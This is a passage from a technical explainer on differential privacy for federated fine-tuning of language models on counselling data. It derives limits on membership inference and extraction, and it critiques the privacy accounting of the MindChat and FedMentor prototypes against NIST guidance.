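
McMahan and colleagues measured the effect on a small model of 1.35 million parameters, using Reddit posts by 763,430 people. With 100 people per round and C = 20, a noise multiplier of 1 meant adding noise of 20/100 = 0.2 to every number in the average, which destroyed the model's accuracy. With 1,250 people and C = 15, the noise fell to 0.012, and the model predicted the next word correctly 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.6% without clipping or noise. With 5,000 people, the noise was 0.003 and the accuracy was 17.5%, almost as good as without privacy, but training took about 60 times as much computation.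 The accuracy figures are partly estimates because, to save computation, the researchers usually trained with 100 people per round and added the noise a larger group would have needed. They had checked in one case that the larger group gave nearly identical results.

Noise is a much bigger problem with only twenty clinics. Suppose all of them take part in every round, with C = 1 and z = 5. The noise in each number of the average is then 5/20 = 0.25. The small LoRA adapter in the earlier example has 65,536 numbers, so the total noise has a length of about 0.25 × √65,536 = 64, while the average update has a length of at most 1. If 20,000 phones took part instead, with the same C and z, the noise would have a length of 0.064, and each client would have the same guarantee.

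Comparing lengths somewhat overstates the effect of noise, because noise points in a new random direction every round and partly cancels out, while useful updates tend to point the same way and accumulate. Over 25 rounds, the noise grows by a factor of 5 and a consistent update by a factor of 25. For the twenty clinics, the accumulated noise would still be about 13 times as long as the accumulated update.

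### How the budget grows over many rounds

Each round uses some of the privacy budget, and composition is the rule for adding up the total. Within a round, an attacker who knows every client's update except one can subtract the known updates from the noisy sum. This leaves only noise if the remaining client was absent, or noise plus an update of length at most C if the client was present.

Along the direction of that update, the attacker must tell apart two bell curves whose centres are at most C apart and whose standard deviation is zC. At z = 5 the curves overlap almost completely, so the attacker learns very little from a single round. But the client's updates may be similar in every round, and averaging 25 rounds divides the noise by √25 = 5. If every client takes part in every round, the attacker can therefore learn as much from 25 rounds at z = 5 as from one round at z = 1.

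The simplest composition rule adds up the rounds' ε values and, separately, their δ values. Here each of the 25 rounds satisfies ε = 0.87 with a δ of 4 in 10 million, so the total is an ε of about 22 with a δ of 1 in 100,000. This greatly overstates the privacy loss. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) sets out an exact formula for Gaussian noise, which gives an ε of 4.4 for the same rounds and total δ.

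The stated ε depends on the accounting method as well as on the training. Ponomareva and colleagues give an example with a million training records, batches of 5,000 and a noise multiplier of 1. After one pass over the data, one standard accounting method gives an ε of 1.2 and a newer one gives 0.59. After 100 passes, the figures are 4.95 and 4.62. The model and its noise are the same for both methods, but the newer method gives a tighter limit.

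Selecting clients at random reduces the privacy loss further, an effect called amplification by sampling. If the server picks one client in a thousand, an attacker who studies a round doesn't know whether a particular client was in it. The reduction can be large when there are many clients. McMahan and colleagues calculated privacy budgets for a noise multiplier of 1 and a δ slightly below one divided by the number of clients.

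| Clients in total | Expected per round | ε after 1 round | ε after 10,000 rounds | ε after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.97 | 1.18 | 7.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.39 | 8.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1.73 | 8.49 | 187.01 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

In the third row, the server picks one client in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, and the budget after a million rounds is 23 times as large. Using more clients per round is therefore clearly better only if they remain a small fraction of the total, or if every client was already taking part. A federation of twenty clinics gains little from sampling, because leaving most of them out of each round would further increase the noise relative to the updates.

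The saving also depends on the selection being random. Phones take part when they are charging or connected, and Ponomareva and colleagues describe random sampling as very challenging in such systems. If the server used whichever phones were available, a privacy budget that assumes random sampling is wrong. Developers of production models have therefore used DP-FTRL, an algorithm whose guarantee does not rely on sampling.

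A company that holds all the conversations in its own data centre doesn't have this problem, because it can choose whose data to use in each round. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) describes how Google researchers fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter language model this way on news articles and posts from a programming forum. They compared picking whole users at random with picking single examples at random and adding enough noise to protect whole users. Picking whole users worked better in most cases, and both methods improved on the starting model. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) puts the scale of this work at hundreds of thousands of users.

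### The limit on membership inference

The limits matter most to Denise if each client is one person. Suppose she received counselling through an app, and the app's developer trained a model across 10,000 users' phones. Someone with the finished model wants to know whether Denise's phone was among them, which would reveal that she was in counselling.

Any attack, however clever, ends in a yes or a no. Let S be the set of models for which the attack answers yes. If Denise's phone took part, the probability of a yes is Pr[M(D) ∈ S], which is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR). If it did not, the probability is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], the false-positive rate (FPR). Putting these into the definition gives

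TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

*That which we call private* (2019) credits this result to earlier work by Hall and colleagues. A second limit comes from applying the definition to the models for which the attack answers no, with D and D′ exchanged. The probability of a correct no can be at most e^ε times the probability of a wrong no, plus δ. Rearranged, this is

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − FPR − δ).

The lower of the two values applies. With δ negligible, both limits together form two straight lines on a graph of TPR against FPR. The first rises steeply from the corner where both rates are zero, and the second runs to the corner where both are 1. They meet at FPR = 1/(1 + e^ε) and TPR = e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The area under the lines is the highest AUC that any attack can have, and it works out as

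maximum AUC = e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

The guarantee also limits how much seeing the model can change an attacker's belief that Denise took part. By Bayes' rule, the attacker multiplies the prior odds by a ratio, which is the probability that training produces this model with her data divided by the probability that it does so without her data. Under pure differential privacy, where δ is zero, that ratio is at most e^ε. A prior suspicion of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. At ε = 1, the odds can rise to at most about 2.7 to 9, or a probability of about 23%.

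| With δ negligible | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest TPR at a 1% false-alarm rate | 2.7% | 20.1% | 99.97% |
| Highest TPR at a 0.1% false-alarm rate | 0.27% | 2.0% | 99.97% |
| Highest AUC | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.9997 |
| Highest suspicion after seeing the model, from 10% | 23% | 69% | 99.7% |

At ε = 1, the guarantee would rule out many of the attacks that succeed on ordinary fine-tuned models. For instance, when Ilić and colleagues attacked a Llama-2 model fine-tuned with LoRA, EZ-MIA detected 17.6% of the training texts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The guarantee would limit detection to 2.7% at the same false-alarm rate. At ε = 3, an attack that strong would still be possible. The limit applies to each client's detection rate, averaged over the randomness in training, whereas the 17.6% is an average over many texts. The two can still be compared because a limit that holds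 for every client also holds for their average.

At ε = 8, the guarantee alone barely limits membership inference. It still rules out high detection rates when the attacker tolerates very few false alarms, with a limit of about 30% at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it allows near-certain detection.

The maximum AUC values in the AUC row are also limits on an attacker's success rate. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) proves that an attacker who starts from even odds guesses membership correctly with probability at most 1/(1 + e^(−ε)), which equals the maximum AUC. At ε = 1, the attacker is right at most 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) reports that attacks can reach the corresponding limit in some cases, so no general formula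 based only on ε and δ can give a tighter bound.

### The limit on extraction

Suppose one of Denise's messages contains the six-digit code to her pharmacy's safe. The code is random and appears on no other client's phone. An attacker prompts the model in any way they like and then makes one guess at the code.

If Denise's phone had not taken part, the model would have no connection with the code, and the guess would be right with a probability of one in a million. Let S be the set of models that lead the attacker to the right code. The definition then gives

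Pr[correct guess] ≤ e^ε × 1/1,000,000 + δ.

To be exact, the attacker might have a favourite guess, so one has to average over all million codes that Denise could have had. The result is the same. With a δ of 1 in 100,000, the limits are:

| ε | Contribution of e^ε | Contribution of δ | Highest chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 in a million | 10 in a million | 1.3 in 100,000 |
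| 3 | 20 in a million | 10 in a million | 3 in 100,000 |
| 8 | 2,981 in a million | 10 in a million | 0.3% |

At ε = 1, almost four fifths of the limit comes from δ, so lowering ε further would hardly help. Reducing δ to 1 in a billion would lower the limit to about 2.7 in a million. At ε = 8, δ makes no practical difference.

A guarantee of ε = 8 is therefore nearly useless against membership inference but still quite strong against the extraction of a random code, because an attacker needs much more information from the model to pick out one code from a million than to decide whether a client's data was used in training.

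Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, proved a general version of this rule for attacks that reconstruct a record, infer one of its attributes or single out a person. Replacing the false-positive rate in the membership limits with the baseline, meaning the chance of success without the model, gives the highest possible success rate.

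Much of what people tell a counsellor has a high baseline chance of being guessed. If someone in the village already knows that Denise has one of four equally likely diagnoses, the baseline is 25%, and the limit on their chance of guessing correctly is 68% at ε = 1 and 96% at ε = 3. The code's baseline also rises if the safe allows more attempts. With 1,000 attempts, it is 1 in 1,000, and the limit at ε = 8 rises from 0.3% to 99.97%. Prompting the model a million times before choosing one code to try would not raise the limit, because only attempts on the safe count as guesses.

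### Why ε and δ can overstate the risk

These limits apply to the worst procedure that could satisfy a given ε and δ. Training with Gaussian noise usually gives stronger protection because it satisfies a range of (ε, δ) pairs, with a larger ε for each smaller δ. Reporting only one pair leaves out the guarantees given by the others.

The 25 rounds with z = 5 are an example. Their budget was an ε of 4.4 with a δ of 1 in 100,000. From this pair alone, an attack with a 1% false-alarm rate could detect a client up to about 80% of the time. But the bell-curve comparison gives the limit for this particular procedure directly:

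TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + √T/z),

where T is the number of rounds and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With √T/z = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the limit is 9%.

Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, found an even wider gap for a published image classifier. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, its training procedure limited the true-positive rate to 61%, while the limit calculated from the usual single (ε, δ) pair was 99.95%. They also warn against comparing ε values computed with different δ values, because a realistic procedure with ε = 8 at a δ of 1 in a billion can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at a δ of 1 in 100,000. They recommend reporting the single number that corresponds to √T/z in the formula above, since it describes the whole curve for this kind of training.

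The US Census Bureau reported an ε of 19.61 and a δ of 1 in 10 billion for the 2020 redistricting data. Those two values alone don't rule out almost perfect attacks. Terada and colleagues used the original guarantee to calculate the ε that would give the same limit on attacks under pure differential privacy. They got about 4.3 at a false-alarm rate of 1% and about 2.9 at 5%.

Real attacks often fall well short even of the exact limits. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) tested an attacker who knew every training image but one, saw every noisy training step, and tried to reconstruct the missing image. The attack began to work well only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for small colour photographs. This is reassuring for whole images, but a diagnosis is only a word or two long and may take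 far less information to reconstruct. The attack also used no prior knowledge of what the missing image might look like. When Hayes and colleagues gave the attacker a list of candidate images, the success rate could differ considerably between training runs with the same ε and δ.

A clinic that publishes only ε and δ therefore gives its patients a valid limit, but often one that is much too pessimistic. If it also publishes the noise multiplier, the number of rounds and how it selected clients, an expert can calculate the tighter limit.

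### What the attacker knows and does afterwards

The derivations above assume nothing about the attacker's knowledge, computing power or method. The limit holds even if the attacker knows every message on the other 9,999 phones and, as Kulynych and colleagues point out, even if the attacker planted some of those messages to make Denise's data easier to detect. This is a major advantage over removing names, because a reader who knows who runs the village pharmacy can still identify that person. A neighbour who already knows a lot about Denise may start from a high baseline, but the same limit applies to how far the model can move them from it.

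The guarantee limits how much one client's data can change what an attacker concludes. It does not prevent the attacker from learning about that client from other people's data. Kasiviswanathan and Smith give the example of a health insurer that learns from a study that smoking causes lung disease, and raises every smoker's premiums. Alice, who smokes, pays more whether or not she took part in the study. A model trained on counselling sessions might learn that people who describe certain sleep patterns often have bipolar disorder. Someone who knows how Denise sleeps could then guess her diagnosis, and would guess the same if her phone had been switched off throughout the training. No procedure can rule out such inferences and still produce a useful model.

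The limit also holds whatever people later do with the model, provided they don't use the training conversations again. The developer can compress the model, combine it with others or publish its weights, and an attacker can study it with future methods. All of this is post-processing, meaning calculation on the output of M. If such a calculation could distinguish D from D′ better than the definition allows, the set of models for which it returns yes would already violate the definition. Hayes and colleagues note that the usual analysis also covers the noisy result of every step. Another client that keeps a copy of the shared adapter from each round therefore gains nothing beyond the stated budget.

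If the developer uses the conversations again, composition applies again. Suppose the developer releases one model with ε = 3 and a year later trains a second on the same phones, also with ε = 3. By the simple rule, the total ε is 6 for someone who has both models. The factor e^ε is then about 403 instead of 20, and the highest possible AUC rises from 0.953 to 0.998.

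## When the stated privacy budget is true: two mental-health systems checked

A privacy budget is a statement about a training procedure, and a developer can print one that the procedure does not meet. Nobody would notice from using the model. If Denise's clinic joins a project that advertises ε = 1, the figure is true only under four conditions:

1. Bounded sensitivity: some step, usually clipping, limits how far one client's data can change the quantity that receives the noise.
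2. Matching noise: the noise is large enough for that limit and for the stated ε and δ.
3. Composition: the budget covers every round of training, and every trial run on the same data.
4. A full count of signals: anything else that leaves the client and depends on its conversations has noise of its own and a share of the budget.

Two prototype mental-health chatbots have enough published detail to check. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* (Xue, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents MindChat, which was trained on synthetic counselling dialogues. *FedMentor* (Sarwar and Dipta, 2025) uses public social media posts, mostly from Reddit. Neither system has used clinic files, so the errors below put no patient at risk. But a clinic that copied either training method would probably copy its privacy budget too.

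### MindChat: noise for one round, training for a hundred

Xue and colleagues started with about 11,000 descriptions of personal problems from two public counselling sites. They had several language models play a counsellor, a person seeking help and a panel of reviewers, which produced about 5,700 dialogues in Chinese. They divided the dialogues by theme among ten simulated clients and trained a LoRA adapter of rank 16 for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Training ran for 100 rounds, with three passes over the local data in each round.

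In every round, each client clips its update to a length of 1 and adds the noise itself before sending anything. The server therefore never receives a clean update, unlike in DP-FedAvg, where the server adds the noise. Xue and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise with a textbook formula,

σ = S × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where S is the sensitivity. With S = 1, δ = 1 in 100,000 and ε = 1, this gives σ ≈ 4.84. MindChat has a clipping step and noise that fits it, at least if 1 is the right sensitivity. But the formula covers a single release, and each client makes 100 of them. Xue and colleagues state ε = 1 for the training and mention no composition over the rounds.

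One can work out the total with zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant of the definition that suits Gaussian noise. It measures the privacy loss of one round by a single number, ρ = S²/(2σ²), and the values for different rounds simply add up. The standard conversion back to ε is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)).

For MindChat, ρ is about 0.0213 in one round and 2.13 over 100 rounds. With the same δ, the total ε is 2.13 + 2√(2.13 × 11.51), or about 12.

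The table shows how the answer depends on what an attacker sees. All its figures are new calculations from the published settings, not results that Xue and colleagues report. The column of exact values uses the formula for Gaussian noise that Terada and colleagues set out, and the last column uses the corresponding limit on membership inference.

| What the attacker sees | ε, standard conversion | ε, exact | Highest detection at 1% false alarms |
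|---|---|---|---|
| One noised update from a client | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.7% |
| All 100 noised updates, sensitivity 1 | 12 | 10.4 | 40% |
| All 100 noised updates, sensitivity 2 | 28 | 25.4 | 96% |
| Only the 100 averages, with equal weights and sensitivity 1 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 4.7% |

The server receives all 100 noised updates, and a sensitivity of 2 is arguably the right choice for protecting clients against it. Sending an update already reveals that a client took part, so the remaining risk is that the update could reveal which conversations produced it. Two different sets of conversations could produce updates of length 1 that point in opposite directions, and these are 2 apart. A sensitivity of 1 covers only whether a real update can be told apart from pure noise. That would matter if clients with nothing to contribute sent noise anyway, but MindChat has no such step.

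Someone who sees only the averages can infer less, because each average contains the noise of all ten clients. The total ρ falls to a tenth, and ε falls to about 3.3. Another client could subtract its own noise, which would raise ε to about 3.5, still more than three times the advertised budget.

For the ε = 1 guarantee to hold against the server across all 100 rounds, at a sensitivity of 1, σ would have to rise from 4.84 to about 49.

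### Does MindChat's usefulness fit its noise?

These totals assume the software added noise of 4.84 to every number in the adapter, which is hard to reconcile with how well MindChat performs.

Xue and colleagues do not give the size of MindChat's adapter. Sarwar and Dipta report that a rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model from the same family, takes up 66.5 megabytes, or about 17 million numbers at four bytes each. If MindChat's adapter has only 10 million numbers, the noise in one client's update has a length of about 4.84 × √10,000,000, or 15,300, while the update itself has a length of at most 1. Averaging over ten clients reduces the noise to about 4,800. Useful updates accumulate faster than noise, but after 100 rounds the noise would still have a length of about 48,000, and the updates together would have a length of at most 100.

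The structure of LoRA makes matters worse. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) writes out what happens when both of the adapter's matrices receive noise, N_B and N_A:

(B + N_B)(A + N_A) = BA + B N_A + N_B A + N_B N_A.

The last term grows with the square of the noise. In a synthetic example, low noise disturbed LoRA less than it disturbed a fully trained matrix, but high noise disturbed LoRA more. *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (2025) describes the same amplification and notes that the obvious fix, freezing one of the two matrices, leaves the adapter unable to learn enough.

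At MindChat's stated settings, the averaged noise in each number of A and B has a standard deviation of about 1.5 after one round. Each entry of N_B N_A is a sum of 16 products of such numbers, so its standard deviation is about 9. The model adds these entries to frozen weights that are typically a few hundredths in size, so it should write gibberish.

GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave MindChat's counselling an average of 2.16 out of a possible 2.25, compared with 1.97 for the unmodified Qwen3-8B. Four postgraduates with expertise in psychology gave MindChat 1.75 and the unmodified model 1.27. In a smaller experiment, also at ε = 1, GPT-4o's scores rose from 1.98 with two clients to 2.06 with six.

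The most likely explanation is that the software added far less noise than the formula requires, perhaps because some step rescaled it, though the paper describes no such step. Alternatively, the judges may have scored a model from a different training run. If the noise was smaller than required, the true ε is higher than 12 and can't be calculated from the published description.

Strong results with this design would be surprising in any case. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that when every participant adds noise separately, the combined noise is much greater than when noise is added once to the total. Developers therefore rarely use this design for tasks as complex as machine learning. Apple uses it to estimate the popularity of emojis, and even there the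 results are useful only for the most popular ones.

### What MindChat's attack test found

Xue and colleagues also tested membership inference on a version with two clients. Each client held 100 synthetic sessions about depression and anxiety. The non-members were sessions on the same theme from outside the training data. If the test used the same schedule as the main training, the model trained on each session 300 times.

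They tried three attacks. The loss attack looks for texts that the model predicts well. Min-k uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, and zlib compares the model's loss with how much ordinary compression software shrinks the text. The table gives the AUC of each attack.

| Stated ε | Loss attack | Min-k | Zlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7245 | 0.6945 | 0.5672 |
| 3 | 0.7186 | 0.6864 | 0.5646 |
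| 5 | 0.7254 | 0.6972 | 0.5675 |
| 7 | 0.7246 | 0.6929 | 0.5666 |
| No noise | 0.7374 | 0.6920 | 0.5712 |

Under the loss and zlib attacks, the models trained with noise had lower AUCs than the one trained without it. Under min-k, however, three of the four models trained with noise, including the one with the strictest privacy budget, were slightly easier to attack than the model without noise. Xue and colleagues' statement that the models trained with noise "consistently achieve lower" AUCs is therefore not true for min-k.

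The differences are also small. For the loss attack, going from no noise to ε = 1 lowered the AUC by 0.013. With 200 members and 200 non-members, an AUC of this size has a standard error of roughly 0.025 if the attack scored whole sessions. Comparing models on the same sessions removes some of that uncertainty, but each row seems to come from a single training run with its own random noise.

Xue and colleagues find the best protection at ε = 3 and suggest that privacy gains level off, or even slightly reverse, when the budget is too tight. Chance is a simpler explanation. Under their formula, the noise at ε = 1 is seven times as large as at ε = 7, yet the loss attack had nearly identical AUCs on the two models. This again suggests that the noise in the software was too small to matter much.

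The noise may still have reduced copying somewhat, even though it made little difference to membership inference. In a separate measurement, the word overlap between the models' replies and the training dialogues increased with ε and was highest without noise.

None of the three attacks compares the fine-tuned model with its public base model, as many stronger attacks do, so an attacker may well be able to achieve an AUC above 0.72 here.

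### FedMentor: noise without a limit

FedMentor has three clients, each with one collection of between 3,281 and 3,553 posts. One collection covers stress, another covers general wellness, and the third covers two risk factors in people's relationships, feeling that they don't belong and feeling that they are a burden. Sarwar and Dipta set each client's budget by how sensitive they judged its topic to be, with ε = 2.0 for stress, 1.5 for wellness and 0.5 for the relationship risks. They give no value for δ.

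Each client trains its adapter, then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ_l/ε, where σ_l depends on the layer's position and on whether the number belongs to matrix A or B. For the client with ε = 0.5, the standard deviation is between 0.008 and 0.024. Sarwar and Dipta based these scales on how well different parts of the adapter tolerate noise. A privacy guarantee would require basing them on how much one client can change the adapter, but nothing in the published algorithm limits that change, since it has no clipping step. *DP-FedLoRA* (2025), a similar proposal for language models on phones and other devices, has each client clip its update before adding noise.

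Adding noise does not guarantee any finite ε unless the size of each client's update is limited. Suppose one client's data would move the adapter by ten standard deviations of the noise, while another's would leave it unchanged. An attacker who knows the direction of the shift can set a threshold halfway, five standard deviations from each centre. The attacker then recognises the first client almost every time and raises a false alarm about three times in 10 million. Differential privacy requires the probability of recognition to be at most e^ε times the probability of a false alarm, plus δ, so ε must be at least 15. If the data move the adapter by twenty standard deviations, ε must be at least 53. The published algorithm takes plain gradient steps, which can be of any size, so for any ε the developer states, some possible data would violate the guarantee.

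The stated budget would hold only if the updates were very small. For ε = 0.5 and a δ of 1 in 100,000, the formula that Xue and colleagues used requires noise 9.7 times as large as the sensitivity. FedMentor's largest noise for that client is 0.024, so the client's influence could have a length of at most 0.0025. Spread evenly over 17 million numbers, that influence would be less than a millionth per number. If the clients clipped their updates to a length of 1, as in MindChat, the noise would have to be about 400 times larger, and even that noise would cover only one round.

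The noise can also shrink during training. After each round, the server checks measures of usefulness, such as how closely the model's answers match reference answers. If any measure falls below its threshold, the server multiplies the noise scale by 0.8. Seven such reductions would leave 21% of the original scale in the eighth round. Valid accounting methods exist for noise that changes during training, but they have to calculate each round's privacy loss from the noise actually used in that round. Here the decision to reduce the noise also depends on scores from the clients' data, and no noise is added to those scores.

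The algorithm also lowers each client's ε by 10% per round, which increases the noise again. Sarwar and Dipta call this updating the budget, but a smaller ε in later rounds does not undo what earlier rounds revealed. Even if every round met its own ε, the total for eight rounds under the simple composition rule would be more than five times the starting value, or at least 2.6 for the client with ε = 0.5.

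Sarwar and Dipta acknowledge as limitations that they did not account for the composition of privacy loss over rounds or test it with attacks, but they do not mention the missing clipping step. The improvement in "safety" they report means that the system's replies are toxic less often, which is unrelated to whether the model reveals its training data.

Their own experiments also cast doubt on whether the noise setting had much effect. They tried three privacy budgets, from 0.1 to 1.0, for the client with the relationship data, which should change its noise by a factor of ten. For Qwen3-0.6B, the three reported scores were identical to the last printed digit at every budget. Random noise of different sizes would normally change at least one score slightly.

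### Signals sent without noise

If a developer fixes all of this, with correct clipping, enough noise and a privacy total for all rounds, the guarantee covers the noised updates and anything calculated from them. It does not cover anything else the clients send. Differential privacy in one release does not protect other releases from the same data, and Near and Darais list this among the "privacy hazards", or common mistakes, that an evaluator should look for.

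Both MindChat and FedMentor weight each client in proportion to its dataset size, so the server has to learthose sizes. A clinic's session count might not be a secret, but if the count on Denise's phone rose from 3 conversations to 40 within a month, that would suggest something had gone badly wrong in her life.

The clients' weights also affect the budget. MindChat's ε of about 3.3 against someone who sees only the averages depends on having ten equally weighted clients, each protected by the others' noise as well as its own. If one client held half of the data and the other nine shared the rest equally, most of the noise in the average would come from the large client itself, and its ε would be about 11, almost as high as against the server. If a client left, the weights of all the others would also change, and the usual sensitivity calculation doesn't account for this.

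Weighting all clients equally solves both problems. The server then doesn't need to know their dataset sizes, although clients with a lot of data have less influence than they otherwise would. Adding noise to the sizes works less well, because the guarantee has to hide a client's entire contribution, which takes noise about as large as the largest dataset size allowed.

FedMentor's clients also return a usefulness score with each adapter. For each client, the system logs the training time, the final training loss and the loss on held-out data. Each loss is an average over real messages, and membership inference also relies on loss. If a clinic's held-out set contains only a few patients, including Denise, a change in the score between rounds partly reflects how well the model now predicts her messages.

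The developer can avoid this by scoring the model on public or synthetic text, which uses none of the budget. If the score must come from private text, each client can restrict its score to between 0 and 1, and the server can release a noised average. With a noise multiplier of 5, the noise in that average is 0.0005 for 10,000 phones, which hardly matters, but 0.25 for twenty clinics, which makes the score useless. Releasing the scores also adds to the total ε. In the earlier example, 25 rounds with a noise multiplier of 5 gave an ε of 4.4, and releasing one score per round with the same multiplier would raise it to about 6.6.

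The privacy loss from choosing settings is harder to notice, because settings look like part of the method. Xue and colleagues chose MindChat's learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, by comparing performance on validation data. This did no harm because the dialogues were synthetic. In a federation of real clinics, each learning rate tried would require another training run on patients' conversations, and the server would receive the updates from every run. Five full runs at MindChat's settings would raise the server's ε from about 12 to about 33.

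An outsider who sees only the best-scoring model learns less, but the choice of setting still depends on the private data. The clipping limit also depends on that data if someone chose it after looking at the lengths of real updates, and so does the number of rounds if training stopped when a private score peaked. Developers can choose all of these using public or synthetic conversations and fix them before the first clinic starts training. Otherwise, they have to count the trial runs in the privacy budget.

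The last signal is the record of who took part. Adding noise to an update doesn't hide that Denise's phone connected to a counselling app's training server at two in the morning, and the developer's logs may keep that fact long after the updates are gone. This record also undermines amplification by sampling, because a server that selects the clients has a record of which rounds each one joined. MindChat loses no protection this way because all ten clients take part in every round, but a large phone-based system might depend on sampling for most of its protection.

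The developer can help protect users by deleting connection logs quickly, sending traffic through a relay that hides the sender's address, and having phones with no counselling data send noise as well. If the app has many other uses, so that its training population includes people who have never spoken to a counsellor, an observer can also infer less from the record about anyone in it.

### What NIST asks evaluators to check

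NIST published its final guidance on such claims, Special Publication 800-226, in March 2025. NIST said in its announcement that a lack of standards makes claims about differential privacy hard to judge, for example when a vendor promises that nobody can be re-identified. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) arranges the factors to consider in a pyramid and lists privacy hazards. The 2023 draft by Near and Darais, which it replaced, explains the reasoning behind the pyramid in detail.

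In the draft, ε is at the top and the privacy unit is just below it. The middle layers include the correctness of the algorithm and the security of the system, and the lower ones include who may access the data and who the guarantee assumes can be trusted. How the data was collected is at the bottom. Each layer depends on those beneath it, so an evaluator has to look at all of them.

Near and Darais describe an ε of 1 or less as conservative and strong in most situations. They are less sure about values between 1 and 20, which many real systems use. MindChat's advertised budget is 1 or less, but its calculated total against the server is higher. Like Gomez and colleagues, Near and Darais warn against comparing ε values that have different δ, and they extend the warning to values with different privacy units. In their example, one procedure with ρ = 0.1 has an ε of 1.45 if δ is 10⁻², and 4.39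 if δ is 10⁻²⁰. A vendor could therefore report a lower ε by choosing the larger δ.

The privacy unit needs to be chosen with particular care for conversations. Near and Darais recommend protecting everything one person contributes, but they warn that it is often unclear whose data a passage of free text is.

To check correctness, an evaluator needs to examine both the formula and the software. Near and Darais strongly recommend established, well-tested libraries, because mistakes in home-made code are easy to make and hard to see. Even a correct formula can fail on a real computer, because computers store numbers with limited precision and a small amount of noise added to a very large number can vanish. Independent checks are also uncommon. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) notes that the reproducibility of this kind of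 research has received little attention. For MindChat, an evaluator could quickly settle the main question by measuring the noise in a few of the updates the clients actually sent.

The trust assumptions have to match the real organisations involved. A budget of 3.3 against someone who sees only averages does not protect Denise if the company running the server also keeps every individual update. Near and Darais consider a guarantee meaningless when one of its trust assumptions fails.

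They also ask developers to publish the original parameters along with the converted ε. Xue and colleagues published the clipping limit, the noise formula and the number of rounds, which lets an outsider find the missing composition. FedMentor's published description gives neither a clipping limit nor δ, so an evaluator cannot do the conversion.

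## What the server can read before noise is added

In DP-FedAvg, the server adds noise only after the clinics' updates arrive, so the company that runs the server can read each update without noise. So can anyone who breaks into the server or obtains a court order for its files. A guarantee of ε = 1 for the released model can therefore be correct even though the company can read everything Denise's clinic sent.

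### Three places to add the noise

The clinics can keep the server from seeing updates without noise by adding the noise themselves. Each clinic can add enough noise to hide its own update, as MindChat's clients do. Or each can add less noise and use secure aggregation, so that the server sees only the total, which contains everyone's noise.

The table compares these options for a clipping limit of 1 and a noise multiplier of 5, the settings that gave an ε of 4.4 over 25 rounds in the earlier example.

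| Where the noise is added | Who sees a raw update | Whom the guarantee covers | Noise in the average, 20 clinics | Noise in the average, 20,000 phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the server | The server | Other clients and users of the model, but not the server | 0.25 | 0.00025 |
| In shares across the clients, with secure aggregation | Nobody outside the client | The server too, if the protocol works and enough clients add their share | 0.25 | 0.00025 |
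| In full on each client | Nobody outside the client | Everyone outside the client, whatever the other clients do | 1.12 | 0.035 |

The difference comes from how independent noise adds up. If K clients each add noise with a standard deviation of 5, the standard deviation of the noise is 5√K in their sum and 5/√K in their average. Hiding one client in the sum takes a standard deviation of only 5, so with secure aggregation each client can add noise with a standard deviation of just 5/√K, which is 1.12 for twenty clinics.

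Adding full noise on every client makes the average much noisier than the other two options do. The average update has a length of at most 1. For the small adapter with 65,536 numbers, the noise in the twenty clinics' average would have a length of 286 with full noise on every client, compared with 64 for the other two options. With 20,000 phones, the lengths would be 9 and 0.064.

Secure aggregation hides each update with random masks that cancel out in the sum. Suppose clinics A, B and C hold the numbers 3, 5 and 2 and want the total. A and B agree on the secret number 40, A and C on 17, and B and C on 88. In each pair, one clinic adds the secret number and the other subtracts it. A sends 3 + 40 + 17 = 60, B sends 5 − 40 + 88 = 53, and C sends 2 − 17 − 88 = −103. The server adds these up and gets 10, the correct total, without learning any clinic's number. Real protocols do this for every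 number in the update and choose the masks so that each masked number looks completely random.

Because the clinics share the job of adding noise, each depends on the others for part of its protection. If ten of the twenty clinics left out their noise, or told the server what they had added, the ε for Denise's clinic over 25 rounds would rise from 4.4 to about 6.6. If all nineteen others did so, only her clinic's own noise would protect it, and ε would be about 28. A dishonest server could cause this by registering fake clients, which would be difficult among twenty clinics that know one another but much easier in an app with thousands of anonymous phones. Clients can allow for some dishonest participants by each adding more noise.

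### How an update reveals words

Gradient inversion reconstructs training text from an update. It works because the gradient contains information about the words that went into the model.

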